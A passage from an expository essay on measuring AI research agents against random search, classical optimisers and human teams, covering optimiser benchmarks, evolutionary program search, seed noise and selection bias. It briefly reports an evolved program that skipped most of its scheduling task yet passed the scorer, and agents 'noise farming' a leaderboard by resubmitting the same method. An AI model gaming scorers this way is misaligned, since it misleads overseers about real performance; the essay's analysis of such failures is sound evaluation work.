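Gains don't always fade with size. The small advantage that remained in Xin's experiment grew as the models got larger, though all the models were tiny and most sizes had only one seed. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) provides stronger evidence from a version of Muon that keeps the norm of each weight matrix fixed. At 1.2 billion parameters, this version was 20–30% faster than AdamW, compared with about 10% for ordinary Muon, and its advantage grew with longer training. It also beat AdamW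 at 8 billion parameters, but the researchers chose both optimizers' settings by hand at that scale.

### AlgoPerf and the gains that survived

AlgoPerf is an open competition for training methods. Its organisers fix the hardware, models and data, and measure how long each entry takes to reach a target score on tasks such as translation, speech recognition and image classification. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round, which drew 18 entries from 10 teams.

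Under the main rules, entrants had to state in advance which settings to tune and over what range, using the same range for every task. The organisers drew five combinations of values from that range, trained with each and took the fastest run that reached the target. They repeated this five times with new seeds and used the median. Under the second set, called self-tuning, each entry got a single run, and any time it spent adjusting its own settings counted towards its total time. An optimiser that works only after 200 careful trials would do badly under either set of rules.

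The organisers also created altered versions of six tasks, for instance with a different activation function, but only after entrants had submitted their final code. An entry that failed on an altered task lost its score on the original too. This discouraged entrants from tailoring their methods to the eight known tasks.

Some entries still clearly beat the baseline, a tuned relative of AdamW called NAdamW. Distributed Shampoo, another matrix-based optimiser, was about 28% faster on average. Under the self-tuning rules, Schedule-Free AdamW, which removes the need to plan how the learning rate falls during training, was about 8% faster than the baseline and was the only entry to beat it. These averages are approximate because they count a missed target as reached at the time limit, but both winners also came first on the competition's main score, which penalises failures more heavily.

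Fair testing at this scale takes a lot of computing. The first round took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight GPUs each. The held-back tasks made only two entries swap places in the main ranking, and the organisers recommended dropping these tasks to save computing and labour. But the tasks may have done more than the ranking shows, since entrants knew they were coming and had a reason not to overfit.

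A newer round used nine tasks and required each entry to use one group of settings for all of them. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled et al., 2026) reports that Schedule-Free AdamW won again, while Lion came 11th of 13. An entry named after AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower running average to AdamW, came second. The entry was set to switch on this second average gradually over 500,000 steps, but no task ran for much more than 113,000, so the addition had almost no effect and the entry was effectively a well-tuned AdamW. An AdEMAMix entry that did use the second average came 12th.

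The same researchers show that the amount of tuning allowed can change which method ranks first. They tried 100 settings each for Muon and NAdamW on all nine tasks and scored them by speed, where higher is better. When they picked the best setting separately for each task, Muon led by 1.97 to 1.51. When each method had to use one setting for every task, NAdamW led slightly, by 0.99 to 0.93.

### Counting the work of a human team

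Two methods given the same number of tuning trials can still use different amounts of training time. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, gave the optimizers Muon and AdamW 23 trials each on small models. Their version of Muon processed data at less than half of AdamW's speed, so its trials took two to three times as long. Muon won all 20 final comparisons when both trained on the same amount of data, but AdamW was ahead on language models when both had the same training time. With one trial drawn at random, Muon's expected result was 13.7% worse than its best, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. After ten trials, both were within 1% of their best.

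Tuning effort is harder to count when people do the tuning. A researcher stops a bad run early, remembers what worked on the last project and asks a colleague for advice, and none of this appears in a log of trials. One trial chosen by a person can also be as useful as several random ones, which was sometimes true of the expert's trials in Bergstra and Bengio's experiments with deep belief networks. Published default settings reflect still more unrecorded work. Lucic and colleagues make this point about GANs that a whole research community had already tuned.

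Most of this doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know which technique is better. They can freeze both techniques and tune them with the same automatic tuner, giving each the same number of runs and GPU-hours, ideally on a model and dataset that neither side used during development. Melis and colleagues, and later Musgrave and colleagues, did roughly this with other people's techniques, although on the usual datasets.

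Alignment studies that compare an AI agent with human researchers need a fuller account of the resources each side used. Suppose an agent makes 100 scored attempts at a problem, two researchers make 20 in a week, and each attempt takes half an hour of GPU time. The agent has used five times as many attempts and GPU-hours. The researchers have used 80 hours of skilled labour, but people also spent time building the agent and writing its instructions. These quantities can't be converted into a single number, so a fair report would list attempts, GPU-hours and human hours separately for each side.

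An automatic tuner can also make the comparison fairer by using the researchers' 80 unused attempts to tune the settings of their best method. This takes 40 GPU-hours and almost no human time. The agent's lead came from tuning if it disappears after this step. If most of the lead remains, the agent probably found a better method, and the researchers can't blame their loss on having had too few runs.

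## Language-model search against random sampling and classical optimisers

The controllers in early architecture search learned about neural networks only from their own trials. A language model's pretraining data includes thousands of papers on training neural networks, so even its first suggestion may be good. An agent can therefore score well without learning anything from its experiments, which makes a high score harder to interpret.

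A popular test case is autoresearch, an open-source project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It gives an agent a script that trains a language model of about 50 million parameters for five minutes. The agent rewrites the script, runs it, and uses the result to decide on the next rewrite. The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode one byte of unseen text, so lower is better. An agent lowered the score to about 0.978 in under 100 attempts. Ferreira and colleagues tested whether an ordinary optimiser could do as well.

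### Nine methods on one training script

Four of their nine methods were classical ones that choose values for the 14 settings: random search, TPE, CMA-ES and SMAC. TPE tries values similar to those that were common in its good trials. CMA-ES draws candidates from a normal distribution around its current best guess, and moves and reshapes the distribution as results arrive. SMAC fits a model that predicts the score of untried values.

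Another four relied on a language model. One rewrote the code freely, as in Karpathy's project. One used the history of trials to pick values for the 14 settings. The other two were versions of LLAMBO, which uses a language model to predict how untested settings would score. Ferreira and colleagues designed the ninth, Centaur, which combines CMA-ES with a language model. They used Qwen, an open model with 27 billion parameters, for the main comparison, and repeated the code-editing and hybrid runs with stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6.

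| Method | May change | Score (mean ± standard deviation) | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur with Qwen | 14 settings | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code-editing agent with Opus 4.6 | Anything in the script | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | 14 settings | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
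| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent with Qwen | Anything in the script | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| LLAMBO, original version | 14 settings | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, later version | 14 settings | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 61% |
| Qwen picking settings | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

Each row averages three runs of 24 GPU-hours, and every run started from a script that scored about 0.991.

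The Opus agent ties with TPE, although Ferreira and colleagues write that it "still falls short of TPE". The difference is 0.0002, and with three runs each, the standard error of that difference is about 0.0019. Centaur with a Qwen model of 0.8 billion parameters also ties with TPE, although they claim it beats every classical method. It scored 0.9766, which is also 0.0002 away from TPE. Centaur with Opus leads TPE by 0.0029, a little over two standard errors, which is promising, but three runs are too few to be sure of the lead.

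The tie between Opus and TPE also counts only training time, not inference time. If Opus took one minute to write each script, its roughly 300 trials would take another five hours, whereas TPE picks its next settings almost instantly. Each Opus call also costs money, so TPE used less time and money overall. When Qwen edited the code, TPE and the other classical methods reached a similar score about four times faster than Qwen did, even without counting Qwen's inference time.

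Qwen came last in the table, below random search, even though it could see every earlier result. Its steps between trials were too small, averaging about a twenty-fifth the length of random search's, so it hardly left the starting point. It still did badly despite almost never running out of memory, although Ferreira and colleagues stress that avoiding memory crashes mattered more than exploring widely. The two LLAMBO versions also saw the full history, but they ran out of memory about as often as random search did.

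Freedom to edit the code helped the same Qwen model a lot, and a stronger model helped further. The 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen made no meaningful progress with code editing, finishing at 0.9910. Opus reached 0.9770, clearly ahead of random search, but it was searching a different space. TPE chose values for a fixed list of 14 settings. A program extracted the list from Karpathy's script, but Karpathy had decided which numbers to put at the top of the file, and the researchers set the ranges by hand. So a cheap optimiser in a space that people had prepared tied with an expensive agent in an open one. When such a list exists, TPE is probably the right place to start. Many alignment techniques have no such list, because the main choice is what data to generate or what to reward, and TPE cannot generate the options.

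Centaur is one way to combine the two. On about 30% of trials, the language model receives the CMA-ES proposal, the position and shape of the distribution CMA-ES samples from, and the recent results. It can then replace the proposed settings with its own, and nearly always does. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 61 and long-range attention in every layer. The language model changed these to 64, which suits the hardware better, and short-range attention, which uses less memory, and the run reached a new best score. CMA-ES then updated on the result as if it had proposed those settings itself.

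Scores got worse when the language model chose more of the trials. When Qwen chose 80% of them, the score was 0.9902, almost back at the starting point. In the one run with a breakdown by source, the language model accounted for 32% of the trials and 25% of the improvements, so its trials were no more productive than average. The model may have helped mainly by steering CMA-ES away from poor regions. Scores varied much less between runs with Centaur than with CMA-ES alone.

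The experiment did not include a blind sampler, which would have asked Opus for about 300 rewrites of the original script without showing it any scores.

### Sampling without the search machinery

Gideoni and colleagues ran that kind of comparison on other problems, mainly testing systems that evolve programs. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, keeps an archive of programs and prompts a language model to improve on some of the better ones. Its code is not public, so the researchers ran ShinkaEvolve, an open system that works similarly and is designed to need fewer attempts.

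The first of two baselines, independent sampling, works like the blind sampler in the sycophancy example. The second, sequential sampling, starts with 20 independently sampled programs. For each later batch, it adds three programs from the previous batch to the prompt, along with their scores. It picks these three at random from the programs that ran without errors, regardless of score. After ten batches it starts again from scratch.

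If independent sampling ties with ShinkaEvolve, the archive, selection and feedback together added nothing measurable. Sequential sampling still shows the model earlier programs and their scores, so if it beats ShinkaEvolve, the more elaborate search was unnecessary but feedback may still have helped. Neither result is evidence against the language model, which wrote the programs for both ShinkaEvolve and the baselines.

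On the mathematical problems, all three methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models with a budget of $20 per problem. The comparison wasn't perfectly matched, because the baselines used only the Pro version while ShinkaEvolve also used cheaper ones to fit more attempts into the budget.

| Tasks | Rival system | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical bounds | ShinkaEvolve | 2 better, 2 equal, 5 worse | 4 better, 2 equal, 3 worse |
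| Ten Kaggle data-science competitions | AIDE | 2 better, 8 worse | 6 better, 4 worse |
| Ten hard scheduling and routing-type puzzles | ShinkaEvolve | 8 better | 8 better |

Gideoni and colleagues count ties as successes, so independent sampling succeeds on 4 of the 9 mathematical bounds and sequential sampling on 6. They conclude that at least one baseline matches or beats the specialised system in every domain. That is true, but it lets the reader pick the better of two baselines after seeing the results. Independent sampling alone lost more often than it won in two of the three rows. In the Kaggle competitions, both baselines also needed an extra step that fed error messages back to the model, because programs written in a single attempt almost never ran.

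The evidence against complex systems is therefore stronger than the evidence against feedback. Sequential sampling, which has three settings and fits in one file of code, did about as well as a system with dozens of settings.

AlphaEvolve's published results are harder to compare because AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more hints from experts. Sequential sampling still matched or beat them on four of the nine problems, which is impressive for $20. ShinkaEvolve did so on three and independent sampling on two. But on the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found 593, one more than the previous record, and no $20 method got past 438. As evidence about larger budgets, Gideoni and colleagues cite a later project on open mathematical theorems, in which a very simple pipeline competed with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars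 per experiment.

### One run per problem

The weakest part of the comparison is that ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each mathematical problem, because of the cost. With up to 2,000 baseline programs per problem, the researchers could estimate how much chance affected the baselines' results, but they couldn't do the same for ShinkaEvolve.

Circle packing suggests that this luck can have a large effect. The task is to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible total radius. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt contains expert advice, such as placing larger circles near the middle. It found its best-known packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with the plain prompt that every method received in the main comparison. ShinkaEvolve narrowly won this problem in the published table, and could easily have lost it with a different run.

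Both baselines found worse packings with ShinkaEvolve's expert prompt than with the plain one, possibly because the expert prompt was written to correct ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes. The prompt therefore needs tuning for each method, like the weight decay in the optimiser comparisons.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, measured the effect of luck by running three systems of this type, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 steps per run. On one task, planning cheap data transfers between cloud data centres, EvoX was on average the worst of the three for a user who ran it once, but the best for a user who kept the best of 40 runs. A ranking from single runs can therefore be wrong for anyone who can do more runs, and even the average single-run ranking takes many runs to establish.

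ShinkaEvolve's single runs could have been lucky as well as unlucky, so they make the results for individual problems unreliable without suggesting that ShinkaEvolve is better than it appeared. The overall finding of rough equality is more trustworthy than any particular win.

Changing the problem made a larger difference than changing the search. As in architecture search, people had set the limit before the search began. The bound fell to 0.3482 when Gideoni and colleagues allowed functions to use eight terms of a series instead of the first four and rescaled the terms to avoid numerical errors. When they capped the radius of the circles in the packing problem, all three methods got stuck at the same lower total, 2.514.

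### Counting tokens instead of programs

Researchers have usually compared systems that evolve programs with independent sampling by letting each generate the same number of programs. A follow-up by the same team, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), shows that this comparison is unfair. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text. Each evolved program used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, because its prompt included the current program and part of the archive, while each independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. With an equal number of tokens, sampling could therefore have made about six attempts for every one it was allowed.

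Oved and colleagues redid the comparison between evolution and sampling at equal tokens for three systems on five tasks, mostly with GPT-5 mini. The gap was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations, and sampling was slightly ahead in one of those. Evolution led by 23% to 28% in the other three, which all involved the Heilbronn problem of placing points in a triangle so that no three of them form a very small triangle. Gideoni and colleagues also found that independent sampling did badly on this problem, while sequential sampling equalled AlphaEvolve's result. Good answers to this problem seem to be able to keep improving through small edits.

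The detailed results don't really support the abstract's claim that the accounting explains most of evolution's apparent advantage. Across the 15 combinations, evolution's average lead was 9% when both methods produced the same number of programs and 7% when they used the same number of tokens. Six times as many samples helped little because sampling had nearly stopped improving. The biggest correction came from checking the programs. When the task was to schedule 300 database transactions, one system had appeared to beat sampling fivefold, but its winning program scheduled three transactions and skipped the rest, and the automatic scorer accepted it. With such programs removed, the lead fell to 2%.

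These numbers may also understate evolution's advantage. The comparison had to stop about a fifth of the way through the evolutionary runs, when the researchers ran out of independent samples. Evolution was still improving at that point, so its advantage could be bigger with a much larger budget, at least on some tasks.

How much an automated alignment researcher gains by learning from its results depends on the problem. Repeated sampling will match an agent at reducing sycophancy if the language model's first attempt is already about as good as it can do, but the agent should do better if methods improve through many small changes. Running the blind sampler is the only reliable way to find out which is the case.

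### Agent scaffolds and noisy scores

Unlike mathematical bounds, alignment benchmarks don't have exact scores, so Gideoni and colleagues' experiment with agent scaffolds is a closer comparison. A scaffold is a program that arranges several calls to a language model, such as one call to draft an answer and another to check it. The task was to find a scaffold that helps a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year in the data they used.

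The researchers compared ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling and ADAS, another system that designs scaffolds. Each search scored its candidates on the 2024 questions, asking every question three times. The researchers then tested the highest-scoring candidates on the 2025 questions. They also included majority vote, in which the model answers each question five or ten times and the most common answer is used.

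The winners of all three searches lost more than ten points of accuracy between the two years, while majority vote lost about five. Nobody had selected majority vote for its 2024 score, so its loss roughly measures how much harder the 2025 questions were. Most of the winners' remaining loss was probably due to luck in the 2024 scores, because the searches had tried dozens of scaffolds and the highest score partly reflects lucky answers. When the researchers scored the winners on the 2024 questions again, ten times per question, the accuracies were lower than the searches had reported. All of the searches' scaffolds also did worse on the test questions than majority vote, which requires no search.

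With ten repeats, ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling were indistinguishable. A run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating a run of the scaffold from independent sampling. This comparison is weaker evidence about the search methods than the mathematical comparison is, because different language models designed the scaffolds. ShinkaEvolve used a mix of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models, ADAS used GPT-4o, and independent sampling used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

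The researchers fixed this fairly cheaply by scoring every candidate roughly, then rescoring only the most promising ones with more repeats before choosing. Independent sampling then found a scaffold that performed about as well as a ten-answer majority vote on the test questions. Better measurement improved the result more than switching from random sampling to evolution had.

### Agents against random draws and older searches

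*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) reports a much larger study, which is the best-known direct evidence that agents beat random search. Over 27 days, two agents, running on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam videos. They chose among six pretrained vision models, several networks for combining the frames, and many training settings. The score is average precision, which is 1 for a perfect detector.

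After 50 experiments, the agents' best score was 0.985, compared with 0.965 for configurations that a program drew at random and trained from scratch. But Li counts the agents' experiments only from the day the last of four serious bugs was fixed. By then, the agents had already completed about 7,500 experiments and discovered that one vision model, V-JEPA 2, worked far better than the rest. The random search started without this knowledge, yet it halved the gap by 100 experiments, reaching 0.975 while the agents were still at 0.985. Both scores are also well above 0.9245, which the paper gives as the best result of the whole campaign, so they are difficult to interpret.

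Li also reports that the choice of architecture explained 94% of the variation in scores, and takes this as evidence that the agents did real architecture search and didn't just tune settings. The share was 50% when each architecture counted equally. Both figures reflect the search space more than the agents, because if one vision model is much better than the others, architecture will explain most of the variation no matter who picks the experiments. In a check on a second dataset, architecture explained 75% of the variation even though all 31 configurations were random. The best random configurations on the first dataset also used V-JEPA 2.

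The agents may still have found it sooner than random search would have, or combined it with better settings. A fair test would give both methods working code, start them from scratch, and run each several times.

Other projects compare architectures found by agents with those from older searches or from people. *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes AIRA-Compose, a Meta system in which eleven agents had 24 hours to combine basic building blocks into language models with a few million parameters. The researchers scaled the best designs up to as many as 3 billion parameters and obtained 14 architectures. At 1 billion parameters, these consistently outperformed Meta's own Llama 3.2 design and designs from Composer, an earlier automated search. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 105 state-of-the-art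 designs from 1,773 experiments on linear attention, an alternative to standard attention that needs less computation. The best design's improvement over DeltaNet, an existing design, was nearly three times that of Mamba2, a well-known human design.

These results are good evidence for the architectures but weaker evidence about the agents. AIRA-Compose's designs still performed well at a size far larger than the one at which agents had selected them. But people chose its building blocks, the limits of the design space and the tests, as *AIRA (AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design)*, a short profile of the system by Scripps AI Enablement, points out. As with NASNet and DARTS, measuring how much the search contributed would require a comparison with random combinations of the same blocks, given the same 24 hours.

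### Newer agents on ten training algorithms

The strongest agents in this group of studies appear in *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, August 2026). Agents had to improve the training algorithm in each of ten research code repositories. The tasks include preference training, pruning a network and making a model forget specific data. An agent had four hours on one GPU and could check its ideas with a quick approximate test. The researchers then ran its code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the result with an evaluator the agent could not use.

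All ten tasks use one scale, where 0 is a useless model, 0.1 is the repository's original algorithm and 1 is a perfect score. Six systems, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, made 290 attempts in total at various levels of reasoning effort. The average score was 0.166. Opus 5 did best, with 0.250. Of the 290 attempts, 124 did worse than the original algorithm or produced no usable model.

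The low averages partly reflect the scale, since nobody expects a small model to answer every competition question correctly, but some individual gains were very large. In one task, a language model learns by trial and error to solve puzzles that take several moves. The original algorithm solved 17% of the puzzles, and five submissions solved all of them. The agents behind those submissions wrote a program to compute the best moves and trained the model to imitate it, a method that random search over learning rates could not have found.

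This one task also strongly affects the ranking. Opus 5 scored 1.0 on it at three effort levels and below 0.2 at the two highest. Without it, Opus 5's average would be about 0.20 instead of 0.25. Each system attempted each task only once per effort level, so it is hard to tell whether extra effort lowered the score or the agent just happened to miss the trick twice.

Chi and colleagues had a language model classify what each submission changed. Of the 263 it could classify, 141 kept the learning method and changed only settings such as the training time, the learning rate or which checkpoint to keep. These averaged 0.126. The other 122 changed the loss, the update rule, the data or the source of supervision, and averaged 0.226, or 0.182 without the puzzle task. Stronger systems made the second kind of change more often, so the changes themselves don't explain the whole difference.

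The baseline is the original code, run for the same 12 hours, but nobody spent four GPU-hours tuning its settings before the final run. TPE could have done this for most of the repositories. It might have matched some of the agents' smaller gains, since 96% of the submissions changed the length of training or the saving of checkpoints. The comparison is also uneven on the pruning task, where the original method removes weights in a single pass with no training. One submission added two rounds of training after pruning and cut the perplexity from 53.4 to about 13. The improvement is real, but a fairer baseline would be pruning followed by ordinary fine-tuning.

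The paper cites Ferreira and colleagues' experiment as showing that an agent's code edits lose to CMA-ES and TPE, but with Opus 4.6 the agent scored slightly better than CMA-ES and tied with TPE. The averages for the agent and TPE, each over three runs, differed by 0.0002.

Comparisons with newer models are scarce. Oved and colleagues repeated part of their work with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and again found a large advantage for evolution on the Heilbronn problem and little on circle packing. They tried a third model on the other tasks, and the size of the advantage changed. AI4AI-Bench has much stronger agents but no blind sampler. Better models could move the result in either direction. They may be better at learning from a long list of past experiments, which is where Qwen failed, but their first attempts will also be better, and that helps the blind sampler as much as the agent.

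## Seed noise and choosing the best of many scores

Luck probably raised the scores of Gideoni and colleagues' winning scaffolds, as it can in any search that keeps the highest of many noisy scores. The same can happen when an automated alignment researcher (AAR) tries 150 training methods and reports the best. How much luck raises the reported score depends mainly on how noisy each score is and how many scores the agent chose from.

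### Where the noise comes from

Training usually starts from some random weights and goes through the examples in a random order. The trained model samples its answers, so it may answer the same question differently a second time. If a language model grades the answers, its grades can vary too. The test also contains only a few hundred of the many possible questions.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) shows how much the seed can matter. They trained a simulated runner called HalfCheetah ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test gave a p-value of 0.0016. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and some will look lopsided, so the example doesn't tell us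 how often this happens. Henderson and colleagues also criticise papers that averaged fewer than five runs, or that did many and reported only the best few.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured the sources of noise separately on five tasks, including image classification and sentiment analysis. They trained each model 200 times for each source, randomising that source and holding the others fixed. The biggest source was the choice of examples for the training and test data. Initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as data order or repeating the hyperparameter search. Overall, the noise was about as large as a typical published improvement on these tasks.

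They also simulated the common practice of running each method once and declaring a winner if their scores differ by at least as much as a typical published gain. This rule picked a winner about 10% of the time when there was no real difference, and missed about 75% of real improvements.

Language models have the same problem. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. They spent weeks comparing training data and recipes before they retrained one configuration with new seeds. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points, which was larger than any difference they had been trying to explain. They estimated that they would have needed about 11 seeds per recipe to reliably detect their largest single-run effect, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points.

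With only three runs, the 95% interval for the noise's standard deviation is wide, from 2.3 to 27.7 points. The variation also looks more like an occasional failure than normally distributed noise. In the lowest-scoring run, the model left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. If one run in three fails like this, two single runs of the same recipe will differ by about eight points 44% of the time. Repeated runs can still establish an effect smaller than the range of scores. Kirouane and Petrocheilos still trust only one accuracy difference, a 6.9-point gap based on 15 separately trained models.

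A seed sweep in *Statistical Properties of the King Wen Sequence* (2026) is closer to Karpathy's autoresearch project, since both train a small language model for five minutes and score it in bits per byte. Two variations on the training procedure had seemed to lower the score by 0.021 and 0.023. Then 30 runs of the unchanged script, each with a different seed, produced scores spanning a range of 0.041. This makes the gains doubtful, but a gain smaller than the range could still be real, because the range tends to grow with the number of runs. If the noise is normal, a range of 0.041 over 30 runs implies a standard deviation of about 0.010, and one run would beat another by 0.022 or more about 6% of the time. A gap that large would be some evidence of a real gain in a single planned comparison, but it would be unsurprising as the best of twenty.

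A model's test score can vary even without retraining. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models 20 times each on mathematics problems, changing only the seed for sampling answers. One test was the 2024 AIME, which has 30 questions worth 3.3 points each. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The 15 is probably a range rather than a standard deviation, because independent answers to 30 questions can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points. Even so, the gains that several papers had claimed for reinforcement learning on a small model fell entirely within the variation in the original model's scores. Running one model on five computer clusters also changed its AIME score by up to 8 points.

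Language-model judges add noise too. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models which of two answers was better, 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts disagreed with the judge's own majority. Many tasks had almost no disagreement, while one reached 56%. Matching the 50-vote verdict 95% of the time took the majority of 11 votes. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model's output repeatable, reduced the disagreement but didn't remove it. These figures probably overstate the noise in ordinary use, because Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers, so some of the disagreement may come from a preference for whichever answer appeared first.

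### The best of 150 equal methods

Suppose an agent tests *n* methods that are all equally good. Each observed score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of σ. The best score is below some value *v* only if every score is below it, so

$$P(\text{best} \le v) = P(\text{one score} \le v)^n$$

If 150 methods all have the same true score, each measured score has a 99.53% chance of being less than 2.6σ above it. The chance that all 150 are below that level is 0.9953 to the power of 150, or about one half. The best of the 150 scores is therefore about 2.6σ too high, and this excess is the selection bias.

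For a test with *N* yes/no questions and a true accuracy of *p*, the noise in one score is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

If 150 methods all have a true accuracy of 50% and each is tested on 200 questions, the standard error of each score is 3.5 percentage points. The best score will be about 59% on average, which looks like a gain of about nine points even though none of the methods has any effect.

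| Equally good methods tried | Average excess of the best score | Excess on 200 questions at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16σ | 4.1 points |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 5.4 points |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 8.0 points |
| 150 | 2.65σ | 9.4 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 11.5 points |

Choosing the best score from ten attempts produces more than half the bias of choosing from 150, so a human team that tries a handful of ideas has the problem too.

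A leaderboard would also seem to show steady progress. The tenth attempt has a one in ten chance of being the best so far, and the hundredth has a one in a hundred chance. The 149 attempts after the first will set four or five new records on average. An agent that hill-climbs will use each record-setting attempt as its new starting point and may write an explanation of why it worked.

More attempts also raised the best score in the earlier example of Old and New, two names for one training method with different tuning budgets. But the settings there really differed in quality, so New's best setting kept its high score after retraining, whereas here the winner's score drops back to about 50%.

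### Shared test questions

The nine-point figure assumes that the noise in each score is independent, which is too pessimistic when every method answers the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates data noise, which comes from which questions are on the test, from prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. An unusually easy set of questions raises the scores of similar methods by about the same amount, so it has little effect on which one scores highest.

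Suppose every method answers 100 of the 200 questions correctly 90% of the time and the other 100 correctly 10% of the time. The average accuracy is still 50%, but *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.09 for every question instead of 0.25. The noise that differs between methods therefore falls from 3.5 points to 2.1, and the selection bias for the best of 150 falls from 9.4 points to 5.6.

More generally, if the scores of any two equally good methods have a correlation of ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). In this example ρ is 0.64, so the factor is 0.6. Methods that an agent develops by making small changes to one recipe probably have highly correlated scores, so their bias could be smaller still. A reader can estimate the correlation from the answers to individual questions, but not from a leaderboard that shows only averages.

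### Estimating how good the winner really is

In practice, some methods are better than others, and a high score is partly luck and partly quality. If the true scores of the candidates also follow a bell curve, the winner's expected true score is

$$\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(x-\mu)$$

Here *x* is the winner's observed score, μ is the candidates' average true score, τ is the standard deviation of their true scores, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The fraction is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from real differences between candidates.

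Suppose 150 methods average 50% and the best scores 60%. The observed scores have a standard deviation of 4.0 points, and the noise has a standard deviation (σ) of 3.5. The observed variance is the sum of τ², the variance of the true scores, and σ², so τ² is 16 − 12.25, and τ is about 2. The fraction of the winner's lead expected to be real is 4/(4 + 12.25), or about 0.25, which puts its expected true score at about 52.5%. Three quarters of its ten-point lead was probably luck. If the methods had differed much more, with τ at 7, the fraction would be 0.8 and the estimate 58%.

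This calculation needs no new training, but it needs the scores of all the candidates, including the bad ones. Readers can't estimate μ or τ from a paper that reports only its best method.

The formula can also discount a real breakthrough too much. The AI4AI-Bench submissions that solved every puzzle, for example, didn't belong on the same bell curve as submissions that adjusted the learning rate. A hill-climbing agent also violates the formula's assumptions, because its later methods build on its earlier ones and may be better on average. The estimate is a reasonable guess until someone retests the winner, but it shouldn't replace the retest.

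### Expected best score for a given budget

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose reporting the best validation score that a given number of random trials would produce on average. Lucic and colleagues' curves for GANs estimated this average by resampling the trials many times. Dodge and colleagues calculate the average directly:

$$E[\text{best of } n] = \sum_v v\,\big[\hat P(V \le v)^n - \hat P(V < v)^n\big]$$

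The sum is over the observed scores, and the P̂ terms are the shares of trials that scored at most *v* and below *v*. The term in brackets is the chance that *v* is the best of *n* draws.

If three trials score 60, 62 and 70, the best of two draws is 60 with probability 1/9, 62 with probability 3/9 and 70 with probability 5/9. The expected best is 66.2. This estimate is slightly too low, because the estimator can draw the same trial twice. The three pairs of different trials have best scores of 62, 70 and 70, which average 67.3. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) proves that the estimator is biased downwards and argues that its confidence intervals are unreliable.

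The curves can reverse a conclusion about which method is better. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of a convolutional network and logistic regression, a very simple classifier, on sorting sentences by sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of up to about ten trials, and the network did better with more. A paper that gave each method 50 trials would have led readers to choose the network, even if they could run only five trials themselves.

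The same method works for the blind sampler because its proposals are independent, so a log of 100 scored proposals can also be used to estimate what 20 would have achieved. It doesn't work for the AAR, because each attempt depends on the earlier ones. Estimating an AAR's expected score therefore takes several complete runs.

Noise also raises these curves. Even if all the methods were equally good, the curve would rise, and it would rise faster with noisier scores. The curve shows the best validation score expected at each budget, which is higher than the true quality of the selected method.

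### Agents that farm the noise

If a leaderboard keeps each agent's highest score, another submission can raise an agent's rank but can't lower it. An agent can therefore improve its rank by resubmitting essentially the same method until it scores higher by chance, which is called noise farming. Arcadia Impact's three case studies, published in August 2026, include two runs in which this happened.

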